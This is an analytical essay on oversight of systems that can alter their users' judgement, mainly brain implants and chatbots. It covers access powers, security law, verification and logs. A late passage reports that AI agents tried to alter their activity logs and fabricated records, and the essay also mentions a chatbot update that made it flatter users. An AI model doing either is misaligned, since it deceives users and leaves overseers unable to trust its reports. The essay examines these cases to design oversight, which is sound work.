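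Switching the system off is too dangerous for some patients. Meier and D'Sa warn that turning off a psychiatric implant may cause extreme distress or endanger the patient or others. Researchers can reduce the danger by setting rules for ending a test early. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* describes a depression trial in which patients had two weeks each of active and sham stimulation, and either they or the research team could end a phase early. This protects patients, but the phases that end early are probably the ones with the strongest effects, so the analysis has to allow for that.

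An insulin pump poses a different problem, because a person with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin. But the wearer can turn off the automation and dose by hand, or judge the pump's performance once blood glucose is back in the normal range. The pump can stay on during that review, because the overseer needs only a clear head.

Some effects also continue after the system is off. Meier and D'Sa note that the effects of deep brain stimulation can take a few hours to wear off, that scarring from the electrodes is permanent, and that prolonged stimulation may cause lasting changes in the brain. They think it conceivable that effects reversible at first may become permanent, which would gradually make the off state less informative. Magnetic stimulation can have longer aftereffects. *Bilateral intermittent theta burst stimulation over the primary motor cortex* describes a Parkinson's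 trial that allowed at least three months between real and sham treatment. Patients also remember what happened while the device was on, so someone who has walked easily for three years will not judge immobility as they did before surgery.

Switching off a chatbot does not undo a belief formed in conversation with it. Someone it has convinced that their sister is dishonest still thinks so the next morning. A month without the chatbot would test whether the person depends on it, but would not restore their earlier opinion. If their opinion did change during that month, the cause might be a talk with the sister.

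Experiments that compare groups of users, such as those of Cheng and colleagues on flattery, measure an average effect, so they can't show what a particular user would have believed without the conversation. A user could randomly assign a flattering or critical chatbot setting to each of many new questions. That might reveal a general tendency to be swayed, but it wouldn't change the beliefs the user already holds.

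### Advance directives and trusted people

If nobody can safely remove the system's influence, an earlier statement may have to replace the answer the person would give without it. In an advance directive, a competent person sets out which treatment they want if they later lose the capacity to decide. Glannon compares the Dutch patient's decision to such a directive, but notes that dementia usually removes capacity slowly and permanently, whereas stimulation removed this man's capacity immediately and reversibly. The doctors could therefore ask him again, so they had less reason to rely on his first answer indefinitely.

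Richter accepts advance instructions for patients who can no longer decide, for example because of untreatable mania. He would not treat them as decisive when only the patient's personality has changed. He thinks it would be too great an intrusion to remove the implant from a competent patient who now objects, even if the patient had asked for its removal before surgery. Under the law Meier and D'Sa describe, an earlier competent decision likewise can't bind a patient who is competent now.

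Directives are therefore useful against severe mania but have no binding force in a case like Ruth's, where the patient remains competent and the influence is subtle. A clinician can still use an earlier statement as evidence, by reading it to the patient and asking what has changed.

A trusted person can help in either case, and can respond to situations that nobody foresaw. Meier and D'Sa point out that clinicians seldom know a patient's life well enough to notice subtle changes. A relative might notice them, but involving one requires the patient's consent if the patient is competent, and brings another person's views into the decision. A spouse who has to repay gambling debts or does most of the caring also has their own interests. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017) argues that families should leave patients room to work out what shared values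 mean to them, because patients may feel alienated if others impose values on them.

It therefore seems best to rely on the trusted person for observations rather than a final judgment. The patient should choose this person before treatment starts and agree with them on what to watch for. Similarly, chatbot users can explain their reasons to a friend before resigning from a job or ending a relationship. The friend should form a view before reading the chatbot's advice, since the advice might persuade them both.

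### Which self should decide

When someone wants one thing before treatment and another during it, there is a good argument for following the earlier preference. The device did not influence that preference, whereas a treatment that makes people content may also make them approve of the treatment. The earlier preference may also fit better with how the person has lived. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) defend an account of authenticity based on a person's values over time, not just what the person wants at the moment.

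But the person may already be ill before treatment begins. Beeker and colleagues describe a 49-year-old woman with severe depression whose doctors asked her to consent to electroconvulsive therapy. When she heard that about one patient in 3,000 died of complications, she said she hoped to be the one. No treatment could have influenced her answer yet, but few people would want it to determine her care. Beeker and colleagues also object to using authenticity as a test of competence, because serious illness can change people's priorities for good reasons and doctors may be tempted to call a choice inauthentic merely because they dislike it.

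The treated self also has to live with the result. Meier and D'Sa add that an implant may in time become part of a person's identity, so that the preferences expressed under stimulation are the authentic ones. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that divorce and bereavement also change how people understand themselves, and that such change is not wrong in itself. They judge it by whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating. This test works well for someone recovering from a long illness, but less well in mania, which can feel liberating while it ruins the person's finances.

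Neither self should have authority just because it came first or because it is the treated one. If the person is competent in only one state, they should make the decision in that state, as happened in the Dutch case. If they are competent in both and their decisions still differ after they have heard both sets of reasons, the law favours the latest decision. A clinician can respect that decision and still recommend the option that is easier to reverse, with a date to review it. Ruth's choice is harder because her cancer may progress if she delays.

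### Second thoughts in a closed loop

A review assumes that the person can still have second thoughts. In *Correcting the Brain?*, Rainey and Erden (2020) worry that a closed-loop device that maintains a mental state could prevent such doubts. The user chooses a target state when the device is first calibrated, and the algorithm then keeps restoring it. If doubt about the treatment comes with the kind of brain activity that the device suppresses, that first choice may be "sealed off" from revision.

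It is doubtful that this would happen completely. Keeping someone's mood within a range does not determine their opinions, and a cheerful person can still decide that a treatment is not worth the trouble. Relieving severe depression may even make it easier for someone to reconsider the treatment. Devices are also rarely calibrated only once. The Berlin patients with adaptive implants went back for repeated programming, and two of them gave up the adaptive mode. However, their implants targeted movement, and their judgement was probably intact when they complained.

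A loop that controlled mood would be harder to trust, because each programming visit would rely on what the patient said under its influence. Pausing the adaptive mode would not solve this, because stimulation would continue. A pause can show whether the patient prefers automatic adjustment, but not what they would think without stimulation.

Before the loop starts, the patient and clinician could agree on dates for reviews with the device switched off, so that reviews don't depend on the patient having doubts. But a competent patient may still refuse when the date arrives, and Glannon would respect that refusal, as would Meier and D'Sa. The patient might refuse because the treatment is working and a relapse would be miserable, or because the device has removed the wish to reconsider. The clinician may be unable to tell which reason applies without switching the device off.

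## Who may read, change and stop the system

People can review a device in its off state only if someone has the power to switch it off. Access control is the rules and technical means that determine who may read a system's data, change its settings or stop it. Engineers usually think of it as a defence against intruders. For a system that can alter its overseer's judgement, it also divides power between people, so that what happens to the patient does not depend on one person being present and acting in good faith.

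### Five powers

Access to a device includes at least five powers: reading its data, changing its settings, updating its software, stopping it, and granting access to others. Older medical devices often did not separate these powers. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they are designed on the assumption that anyone who can connect has permission to do so. The table shows who could hold each power and what each kind of failure might look like.

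| Power | Possible holders | Holder absent | Holder impaired | Holder coerced | Holder dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Patient, clinician, manufacturer, auditor | Faults go unnoticed | Holder misreads a warning | A partner or employer sees the data | Holder sells data or hides a fault |
| Changing settings | Clinician; patient within limits | A bad setting lasts until the next visit | A manic patient raises the current | Patient changes a dose under pressure | Settings serve a study or a sale |
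| Updating software | Manufacturer, with patient's or clinician's consent | Known flaws stay open | Patient approves a change without understanding it | Someone forces the company to alter devices | The device's behaviour changes unseen |
| Stopping the system | Patient, clinician, emergency staff | Harmful action continues | Patient cannot stop it, or no longer wants to | Someone makes the patient give up treatment | Holder invents an emergency |
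| Granting access | Patient, clinician, trusted person | A new doctor cannot get in | Patient admits a swindler | Patient admits an abuser | Holder locks the patient out |

Two of these powers can override the rest. Anyone who can grant access can give an ally all the other powers, and anyone who can update the software can rewrite the rules that keep the powers separate. It would be sensible to require two people to agree before either power is used in a way that affects treatment. An auditor needs to read a great deal but has no reason to change anything.

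No single person or organisation can safely hold all five powers. The patient has the best claim to them, but the system may have changed the patient's judgement. The clinician is usually not with the patient. With a chatbot, the company holds most of the power, since it decides when to replace the model users talk to.

### Logins, permissions and encryption

When a nurse opens a patient's stimulator records on a clinic tablet, **authentication** establishes that the tablet belongs to the clinic, that the user is the nurse, and that nobody has altered the messages in transit. **Authorisation** determines what the nurse may do, such as read the recordings but not raise the current. **Encryption** scrambles the recordings so that only someone with the right key can read them.

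**Least privilege** means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA guidance document for manufacturers, gives the example that someone who steals a patient's login should not be able to change a drug dose or reach functions reserved for clinicians and the manufacturer. It also recommends that devices "deny by default", refusing any request that their rules do not expressly allow.

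These measures keep out people without valid credentials, but they offer little protection against harmful use by someone who has them. A manic patient can still log in, and a controlling husband who knows his wife's code may pass as her. Someone has to decide who should be allowed to read, change or stop the system before software can enforce the decision.

### What Schroder and colleagues recommend

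Schroder and colleagues worked out the risks for a typical patient whose brain-computer interface (BCI) has a wireless connection. They assume that most attackers would be opportunists with little skill, and that well-known people would face more determined ones. The danger is not purely hypothetical, since researchers demonstrated remote attacks on an insulin pump in 2011. Their main recommendations to manufacturers are:

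- **Separate permissions.** One login allows a person only to view data, and another allows changes to settings. The patient can grant either kind, and can reset or block a login.
- **Wireless on demand.** The patient can turn the network connection on and off, and remove devices that the implant previously trusted.
- **Updates without surgery.** The implant checks each update when it is downloaded, transferred and installed, and returns to a working version if installation fails.
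- **Encryption in transit.** The implant encrypts whatever it sends out of the body.

Schroder and colleagues did not test these proposals on patients. In their example of the wireless switch, the patient operates it from a phone with a Bluetooth link to the implant, so that link has to stay available. The phone then gives access to the implant, and it may end up in the hands of a thief, a relative or an unconscious patient's rescuers.

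Sirbu, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, add that a failed update must never leave the implant unusable until a surgeon can reset it. They want implants to remain updatable for at least 12 to 15 years. They concede that hardware flexible enough for this uses more power, and the extra heat is a concern because brain tissue tolerates a rise of no more than about one degree Celsius.

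Limited power is also the usual explanation for missing encryption. Schroder and colleagues report that seven leading BCI products did not encrypt data, but their evidence is a 2020 survey that covered several laboratory chips as well as devices from Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink, so not all of them were products. The survey was also conducted by the designers of HALO, a research chip and the only device in their comparison with encryption. HALO does show that encryption can fit within a 15-milliwatt limit.

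The survey is too old to show what implants do at the end of 2026. Medtronic's Percept already has some of the recommended features, such as different controls for patients and clinicians and updates without surgery. Cooley's *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026), a law firm's overview, says industry leaders are already building security into their devices. That is encouraging, but the overview did not test any implants. A patient who wants to know whether a particular model encrypts its transmissions should ask the manufacturer for a written answer.

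### A lock that opens with a thought

Some BCIs turn the brain activity of paralysed people into words. They normally decode attempted speech, in which the person tries to move the mouth and tongue. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied whether such devices could also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. The four participants had severe speech loss and electrodes in the motor cortex.

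Inner speech produced a weaker version of the same activity as attempted speech. In the three participants tested, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could read inner speech better than chance. Two participants also counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to use words, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. Free thought was much harder to read, and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from it.

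To prevent leaks, Kunz and colleagues built a decoder for inner speech that stays locked until the user thinks a keyword. They chose "chittychittybangbang", which has a distinctive sound and rarely comes up by accident. One participant, a 68-year-old woman with the motor neurone disease ALS, tested it in real time. Following cues on a screen, she silently said each of 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. The decoder correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%).

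With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 93.2% to almost 100%, so the true error rate could be nearly 7%, which would be a nuisance over a whole day of thinking. The score also applies only to the lock. In separate tests of inner speech, the decoder got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% wrong with 125,000 words.

The keyword shows that the user wants to speak, but does not verify who the user is. While the lock is closed, the electrodes still record and the decoder still runs, but the software suppresses the output. Someone with access to the recordings could try to decode them separately, and a software update could remove the lock. The keyword therefore lets the user control what the device says aloud, but not who reads the data.

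Kunz and colleagues also tried a different safeguard for devices that decode attempted speech, training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. The decoder then ignored inner speech in most cases and decoded attempted speech as well as before, but they tested this only on recorded data.

### Patients and their own recordings

Patients often have less access to their implant's data than the people who treat or study them, as with the Percept. In a 2020 survey cited in *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*, 58% of BCI researchers thought patients should be able to get their raw neural data when a study ends. Most also wanted safeguards to stop people from donating or selling it.

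Some participants want more control over their data. The Record reports that a man named Buckwalter joined an implant study and later became uneasy that his consent form contained no specific protections for his data. He now wants the right to access and own it. Mass General Brigham's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users* (2026) summarises an analysis by Julian Sandbrink and Michael Young of where present rules may fall short. The gaps they list include uncertainty about who owns the data and how much control individuals have over it, and too much faith in removing names from data.

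Medical privacy law may not protect everything an implant records, though a patient may assume it does. Saver and Saver (2026) explain in *Neural Implants* that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally covers information handled by healthcare providers, insurers and some of their business partners. Data that goes to the manufacturer for its own use may fall outside it. In a few states, laws written specifically for neural data fill some of the gap. The FDA's guidance does not, because the agency generally does not count a loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on safety.

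For oversight, the best reason to give patients their data is that they can take it to someone else, such as a second clinician who could notice a current stuck at its limit that the first had missed. Few patients could interpret a raw voltage trace, so they also need a readable summary of when the current changed, when it reached a limit, and who logged in and what they changed. The researchers' worry about selling data is reasonable, since patients short of money might agree to a sale they would otherwise refuse. But a rule against buying neural data would address that worry and still let patients see their own.

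### Emergency access

An unconscious patient with a stimulator may arrive at a hospital far from home, where the staff have no login for the device. If the device blocks anyone without a login, it may keep harming the patient. A universal emergency code would give the staff access, but it will eventually leak and expose every patient with the same model. The FDA's guidance warns against passwords that are the same for every device.

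Requiring physical presence can help prevent unauthorized use. For operations where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, the guidance recommends an additional physical action, such as pressing a switch. It also describes a programming device that gains extra privileges through a signal that works only at very short range. An emergency control could use the same principle to give a doctor at the bedside access without opening it to strangers on the internet.

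Emergency staff don't need all five powers. They may need to stop the system, but not to read months of recordings or reprogram it. Because turning the system off completely can be dangerous, a clinician should choose each patient's emergency setting in advance, such as no current or a low fixed current. An abusive partner can also get close enough to a patient to use emergency access, so the device should record every emergency use and inform the patient and the clinic afterwards.

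### A stop made under the device's influence

A patient may want to stop stimulation because it is failing, or because it has made them despondent. Requiring a clinician's approval for every stop could guard against the second case, but the patient then could not stop the device alone when it might be doing the most harm.

A patient's wish to stop stimulation may itself be caused by the stimulation. If so, that influence should fade once the current is off, and a clinician can ask the patient again. But if the wish was sound and a clinician refuses it, both the harm and the influence continue. This is a good reason to honour the stop immediately and discuss it afterwards. Restarting should require the patient's agreement if the patient is competent, since otherwise the clinician could undo the stop at any time.

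The argument is weaker when stopping is dangerous, as it may be with some psychiatric implants. In those cases, the stop control could switch the implant to a milder setting that the patient and clinician agreed on beforehand.

A stop button doesn't help if the device has made its user too content to press it. In cases like that of the manic Dutch patient, a trusted person could have the right to demand a prompt clinical review but not to switch the device off, which would limit the harm a spiteful or mistaken relative could do.

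### Repairs that can also change the patient

An implant may stay in the body for more than a decade, and people will find flaws in its software during that time. The manufacturer must be able to fix them quickly. But the access it needs for repairs also lets it change when and how strongly the device acts on the brain, possibly without the patient noticing.

Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the device installs only updates whose signature it can verify. A valid signature shows that the update came from the manufacturer and that nobody has tampered with it, but not that the update is good for the patient.

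Schroder and colleagues want an implant to be able to return to a stable version of its software when an update goes wrong, but the FDA advises against downgrades unless safety makes them absolutely necessary, because older versions may contain flaws that attackers already know about. The FDA suggests that the manufacturer could sign a specific authorisation for each exceptional downgrade. This would reconcile the two aims, but a patient who felt worse after an update could not return to the old version without the company's help.

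A security repair that leaves the treatment unchanged could install promptly, with a notice to the patient, but a change in how the device controls stimulation should wait until the patient and clinician have agreed to it. The weakness of this rule is that the manufacturer decides which kind of update it is sending. Someone outside the company has to be able to check that classification, which requires proof of which software is running.

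The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users shows a risk and a benefit of central control. The company changed the system without asking users, but it could also begin withdrawing the change within days. If every user had needed to approve updates, both the fault and the repair would have spread more slowly.

### What US law requires of manufacturers

In the United States, repairing security flaws is a legal duty for many devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, listed in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to companies that seek permission to market a "cyber device". This is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The company must:

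- give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after the device is on sale, including how it will disclose them
- maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches for known unacceptable flaws on a regular, justified cycle, and for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible
- give the FDA a list of the device's software components, including those from other suppliers
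- meet any further requirements that the government sets by regulation

The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. A Bluetooth radio, a USB port or a magnetic link between an implant and its programmer is enough, even if the manufacturer never meant the device to go online. The government may exempt types of device.

Many older implants fall outside section 524B because its requirements do not apply to applications submitted before 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Implants last long enough that some of these devices will still be in use in the 2030s. An older device comes under the law if its manufacturer later makes a change that needs a new application of the kind the law covers.

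The FDA's final guidance of 3 February 2026, which replaces a version from June 2025, explains how the agency expects companies to meet these duties. The revision made minor changes to match new rules on quality management, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), and the guidance does not mandate specific technical measures. A company must provide patches, but signed updates and separate permissions for patients and clinicians are recommendations, and the company may propose another approach.

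Section 524B also does not address a patient's right to read data or refuse an update. It sets out the company's duties to the regulator. The guidance lists a changed algorithm among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, if the software's structure and connections stay the same. Such a change needs less security paperwork even if it alters the treatment. The FDA may still examine it for safety and effectiveness, but a security review alone is not designed to catch a change in how a device affects its user's mind.

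### When the company is gone

All these arrangements assume that the manufacturer still exists. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures and greatly helped her. Saver and Saver recount that its maker, NeuroVista, went bankrupt during the trial, leaving nobody to monitor the device or replace its batteries. Her husband offered to buy it, but the company refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts. Surgeons removed the implant, although she very much wanted to keep it.

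Saver and Saver use a consensus definition of abandonment: a failure to support the medical needs of patients who, through no fault of their own, lack the medical, technical or financial means to keep using an implant safely and effectively. This can happen when a company goes bankrupt or drops a working device because the market looks too small, or when an investigator moves to another hospital. In BROADEN, a trial of implants for depression, the sponsor stopped the study after disappointing average results, but 44 participants believed they had benefited and asked to keep their devices. The company had promised to pay for either removal or rechargeable batteries, but not for maintenance and further surgery, which some participants could not afford.

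Several commercial failures have affected larger groups, including two described in a report reposted by The Living Library. Nuvectra, which made a spinal stimulator for chronic pain, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after surgeons had implanted its device in at least 3,000 people. Second Sight ended support in 2020 for about 350 people who used its retinal implant to see. George Kouvas, a bioethicist quoted by the University of Basel, says that losing support can be traumatic because people often come to regard an implant as part of themselves.

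The case of Autonomic Technologies shows that control of software can matter as much as money. After the company halted its trials of a stimulator for cluster headaches in 2019, more than 700 users wanted to keep using the device. They needed the company's software to recalibrate it, but the company would not let them. They regained access only after another firm bought the rights and the FDA gave the device a special designation meant to speed its development.

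Patients have little legal protection against losing support for an implant. Saver and Saver conclude that claims under tort, contract and research law are unlikely to succeed, partly because people can validly consent to an implant without any promise of later support. Many may not realise they have done so. In one study they cite, about a third of participants could not recall any discussion of access after the trial, even within a few weeks of the consent conversation.

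Saver and Saver recommend that sponsors put money in escrow to pay for care after a study ends. They also propose a registry, and common technical standards that would let another company's equipment work with the implant. Sirbu and colleagues point out that NeuroVista's system depended on a custom handheld device that only the company supplied, and that an implant using common wireless standards would have been easier for someone else to maintain. However, Saver and Saver warn that special burdens on neural implants could deter companies from developing them, and they note that other treatments carry some of the same risks.

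Money and standards would not keep an implant's software up to date if nobody could sign the updates. A company could leave its source code and signing keys with an independent body, which would release them to a successor if the company failed. That body would then also hold the most dangerous power in the table, since a leaked key could let an outsider alter every implant that accepted it. Splitting the key among several institutions, so that none could use it alone, would reduce that risk. Patients would still need a successor with the skill and money to maintain the software.

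## Checking that the system does what it is said to do

A patient who accepts an update to an implant usually has only the manufacturer's description of what it does. Checking that description means answering four questions, and each needs its own evidence. For an adaptive stimulator, they are:

- **Is the specification right?** The stimulator may follow its rule exactly while the rule does nothing for the patient.
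- **Is the approved software the one running?** The implant may have missed an update, or somebody may have altered its software.
- **Does the software behave as specified?** A programming error might let the current pass the clinician's limit in rare circumstances.
- **Does it still do so after a change?** An update, or learning by the device itself, may bring in a fault that earlier tests could not have found.

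A reassuring answer to one question about a system can hide other problems. For example, an implant may provably run the approved software even though that software contains a dangerous error.

### Choosing the right specification

Marks, Piper and colleagues distinguish verification from validation in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*. Verification means making sure that a system behaves as expected, and validation means making sure that it meets the need it was built for. Engineers usually verify a closed-loop stimulator on a test bench, with real or simulated signals, but validating it usually takes a clinical trial.

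Some spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain can meet their specification without achieving its purpose. Each pulse makes nerve fibres fire, and the device records their combined electrical response and adjusts the next pulse to keep that response at a target size. But the recorded response also shrinks when the patient moves and the spinal cord shifts away from the electrodes, as Marks and colleagues explain in their longer paper on such controllers. The device then has to activate more fibres to bring the response back to its target, so the measurement stays steady while the real dose to the nerves changes. Testing the software alone would not reveal this error. Marks and colleagues consider it smaller than the variation under a fixed current, so patients can still benefit.

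Validation is easier when doctors can count the outcome. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant monitors for signs of a coming seizure and responds with short bursts of current. In a post-approval study, seizures fell by 82% among the 255 participants with data from around the third year. That figure leaves out 69 of the 324 people who received the implant.

Chatbots have no outcome as clear as a seizure to check against. If a company specifies that its chatbot must not flatter users, it has to say which replies count as flattery. Researchers already disagree about that, as in the dispute over Cheng and colleagues' human baseline.

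### Proving which software is running

The digital signature on an update does not show what the device is running a year later. Attestation can provide that evidence, typically in four steps:

1. When the device starts, a small program built permanently into its chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
2. The clinic's tablet sends the device a random number that it has never used before.
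3. The device signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a secret key in protected hardware.
4. The tablet checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved versions.

The random number prevents a tampered device from replaying an old, honest answer.

Attestation identifies the software but does not evaluate it. Clinicians choose the thresholds and limits, so two implants with the same fingerprint can also treat patients very differently. The signed evidence should therefore cover the settings too. Marks and colleagues explain that some detection thresholds in NeuroPace's implant also adjust continuously to the patient's own brain activity. The implant would become quicker or slower to stimulate while its fingerprint stayed the same.

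Chatbot users usually have no such check. They see a model's name, but the company can change the model or its hidden instructions without changing the name.

An approved fingerprint also does not show whether the running software matches the code that people reviewed. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a device runs. Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a compiler could insert instructions that nobody would find in the source code.

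Ken Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it translated a computer's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source. The source looked clean, but every compiler built from it with the corrupted one contained both alterations. The University of Cambridge course notes *Reflections Trusting Trust* trace the idea to a student exercise in writing a program that prints itself.

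Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, according to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). He had also altered the tool people would have used to inspect the machine code. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his moral: "You can’t trust code that you did not totally create yourself." *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes the same kind of attack through a utility that processes compiled programs, rather than through the compiler.

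David Wheeler set out a partial answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). An examiner translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final product should match it bit for bit. The unrelated compiler can have other faults, provided it doesn't contain the same trick.

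A match shows only that the source code and the machine code correspond. Somebody still has to read the source code and decide whether it is safe. An outsider could do any of this only if the manufacturer handed over its source code and build tools.

### Proving a property of a pacemaker

Tests cover some of the situations a device may meet, while formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds in every situation a model allows. Pacemakers suit formal verification because their rules consist largely of timers.

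In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* (2012), Zhihao Jiang, Miroslav Pajic and colleagues modelled a pacemaker from Boston Scientific's descriptions of its algorithms and connected it to a model of the heart whose beats could come at many different times. A program called a model checker explored every state the two models could reach together and confirmed two basic properties: the ventricle, the heart's lower chamber, never waited longer than the set maximum for its next beat, and the pacemaker never paced it sooner than the set minimum after its last beat.

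A pacemaker with both properties can still make the heart race. In a condition called endless-loop tachycardia, the pacemaker paces the ventricle and the electrical signal travels backwards to the atrium, the upper chamber. The pacemaker registers this signal as a natural beat and paces the ventricle again after its usual delay, which sends another signal backwards. If the minimum interval is half a second, the pacemaker can drive the heart at 120 beats a minute at rest without violating either property. The fault arises from the interaction between the heart and the pacemaker's timers, so engineers can find it only by checking the two together. Jiang and colleagues also modelled this condition and the pacemaker's algorithm for ending it.

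The proof applies to the models. It fails if a real heart does something that the model heart cannot, or if a programmer makes a mistake in turning the model into code.

The threshold rule of an adaptive brain stimulator is simple enough for similar treatment. Engineers could prove that the current always stays within the clinician's limits, whatever the electrode picks up, but no model of the brain is good enough to prove that the patient will walk better. Engineers cannot prove that a chatbot leaves a user's judgement intact, because nobody has defined that property mathematically.

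### What a clean test record shows

When testers cannot prove that a system works as claimed, they count its failures. Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no test fails, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The boundary is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a p of about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

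Passing 300 tests in a row shows only that a system's failure rate is below about 1%. A system that fails once in 100 tests on average would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300, and one that fails once in 1,000 would have a 74% chance.

A rate that sounds tiny can matter a great deal in a device that makes a decision every second:

| Clean tests | Failure rate they rule out | How often a device with that rate would fail |
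|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Every 100 seconds |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Every 2.8 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | Every 12 days |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | Every 3.2 years |

A single implant that makes one decision a second makes three million in five weeks, but the calculation assumes independent tests, and these decisions are not independent. The brain signal hardly changes from one second to the next, and the patient, the electrodes and the settings stay the same. Testers therefore learn very little from five weeks with one patient about another whose electrodes sit a millimetre lower. If they see even one failure, they need about 4.7 million decisions, rather than three million, to support the same claim.

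Serious harm is better measured per patient-year (one patient using the device for one year) than per decision. In the ADAPT-PD trial of adaptive stimulation, no serious device-related event occurred during ten months of follow-up. If all 45 participants completed it, that is about 37 patient-years, and the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/37, or about 0.08 serious events per patient-year. The trial therefore can't rule out a rate of one serious event every 12 or 13 years for a typical patient, and people may live with these implants for longer than that.

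### Limits outside the algorithm

Since testers can't rule out every rare failure, designers also try to contain the damage. One way is to set a safety limit, a fixed bound that the system's actions may not cross. Marks and colleagues describe one in NeuroPace's implant. When the implant detects a possible seizure, it delivers up to five rounds of stimulation, each of one or two bursts. If the detector still signals a seizure after that, stimulation stops until the detector has reset and found a new event, so a detector that got stuck signalling a seizure would trigger no more than five rounds. The clinician also sets a maximum number of episodes a day.

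A separate circuit or program should enforce such a limit, so that an error in the main algorithm can't disable it. The limit can also be much simpler than the algorithm, which makes it easier to test and sometimes to prove correct.

Stopping is not always the safest response to a fault. Marks and colleagues recommend a fallback mode, which can be a steady setting within the safe range that no longer follows the brain signal. For instance, an adaptive stimulator may return to continuous stimulation if electrical interference overwhelms its amplifiers. The device should stay in that mode until its records show that the fault has gone.

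In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025), 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland discussed what they would need to know about such systems. Seven stressed the need for clear safety boundaries, for example to prevent a harmful adjustment while a patient is driving.

A limit on each action doesn't prevent harm that builds up from permitted actions. Brain stimulation can make a patient manic at a current that is harmless to brain tissue. The problem is worse with chatbots. A company can cap the length of a session or block instructions for making a weapon, but it can't cap flattery in the same way, because flattery has no unit of measurement.

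### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

When something goes wrong, investigators need a reliable record of what the system did. Whoever controls the record may have reasons to change it. OpenAI found that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had tried to alter their activity logs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audits also found models that fabricated records without telling the user.

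A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible by linking its entries. Suppose entry 41 records that a clinician set the upper limit to 2.4 mA. Entry 42 includes a fingerprint of entry 41, and each later entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone later changes 2.4 to 3.0, entry 41 no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 42. To hide the change, the forger would have to rewrite every later entry as well. The device therefore regularly sends its latest fingerprint to somebody outside the company, such as the patient's clinic, which can detect even a full rewrite by comparing that fingerprint with the log.

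The log still can't show events that the device never recorded, and protecting a false sensor reading from tampering doesn't correct it. Someone could also forge entries made since the device last sent out a fingerprint.

Implants can store little data. NeuroPace's implant holds up to 53 minutes of brain recordings and 28 days of hourly event counts, but only one or two days of individually timed events. If a patient has many seizures over a weekend and nobody transfers the data, the detailed record may be gone by the middle of the week.

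### Testing again after a change

A clean test record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If an update could affect every decision, the count of clean decisions restarts at zero unless the company can show that the update did not change the relevant part of the software.

A full review of every update would be slow, so US law lets the FDA authorise some changes in advance. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes it describes without a new application. Under the agency's guidance on AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and release them, and assess their risks and benefits.

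For example, the maker of an adaptive stimulator might plan to improve the filter that removes movement noise. The plan could require the company to test each new filter on stored recordings from 200 patients, leave the current limits unchanged, and restore the old filter if complaints rise. Making the implant respond to mood would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

Small losses can accumulate under such a plan. If each version may perform one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can lower performance by ten points without breaking the rule. The company should also compare each version with the original. It should look at individual patients too, since an update that improves the average result may leave some of them worse off. A patient who already does a daily movement test could compare results from the weeks before and after an update.

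Plans also cover only changes that somebody foresaw, and tests written years earlier may miss new kinds of fault, as OpenAI's tests missed flattery in 2025.

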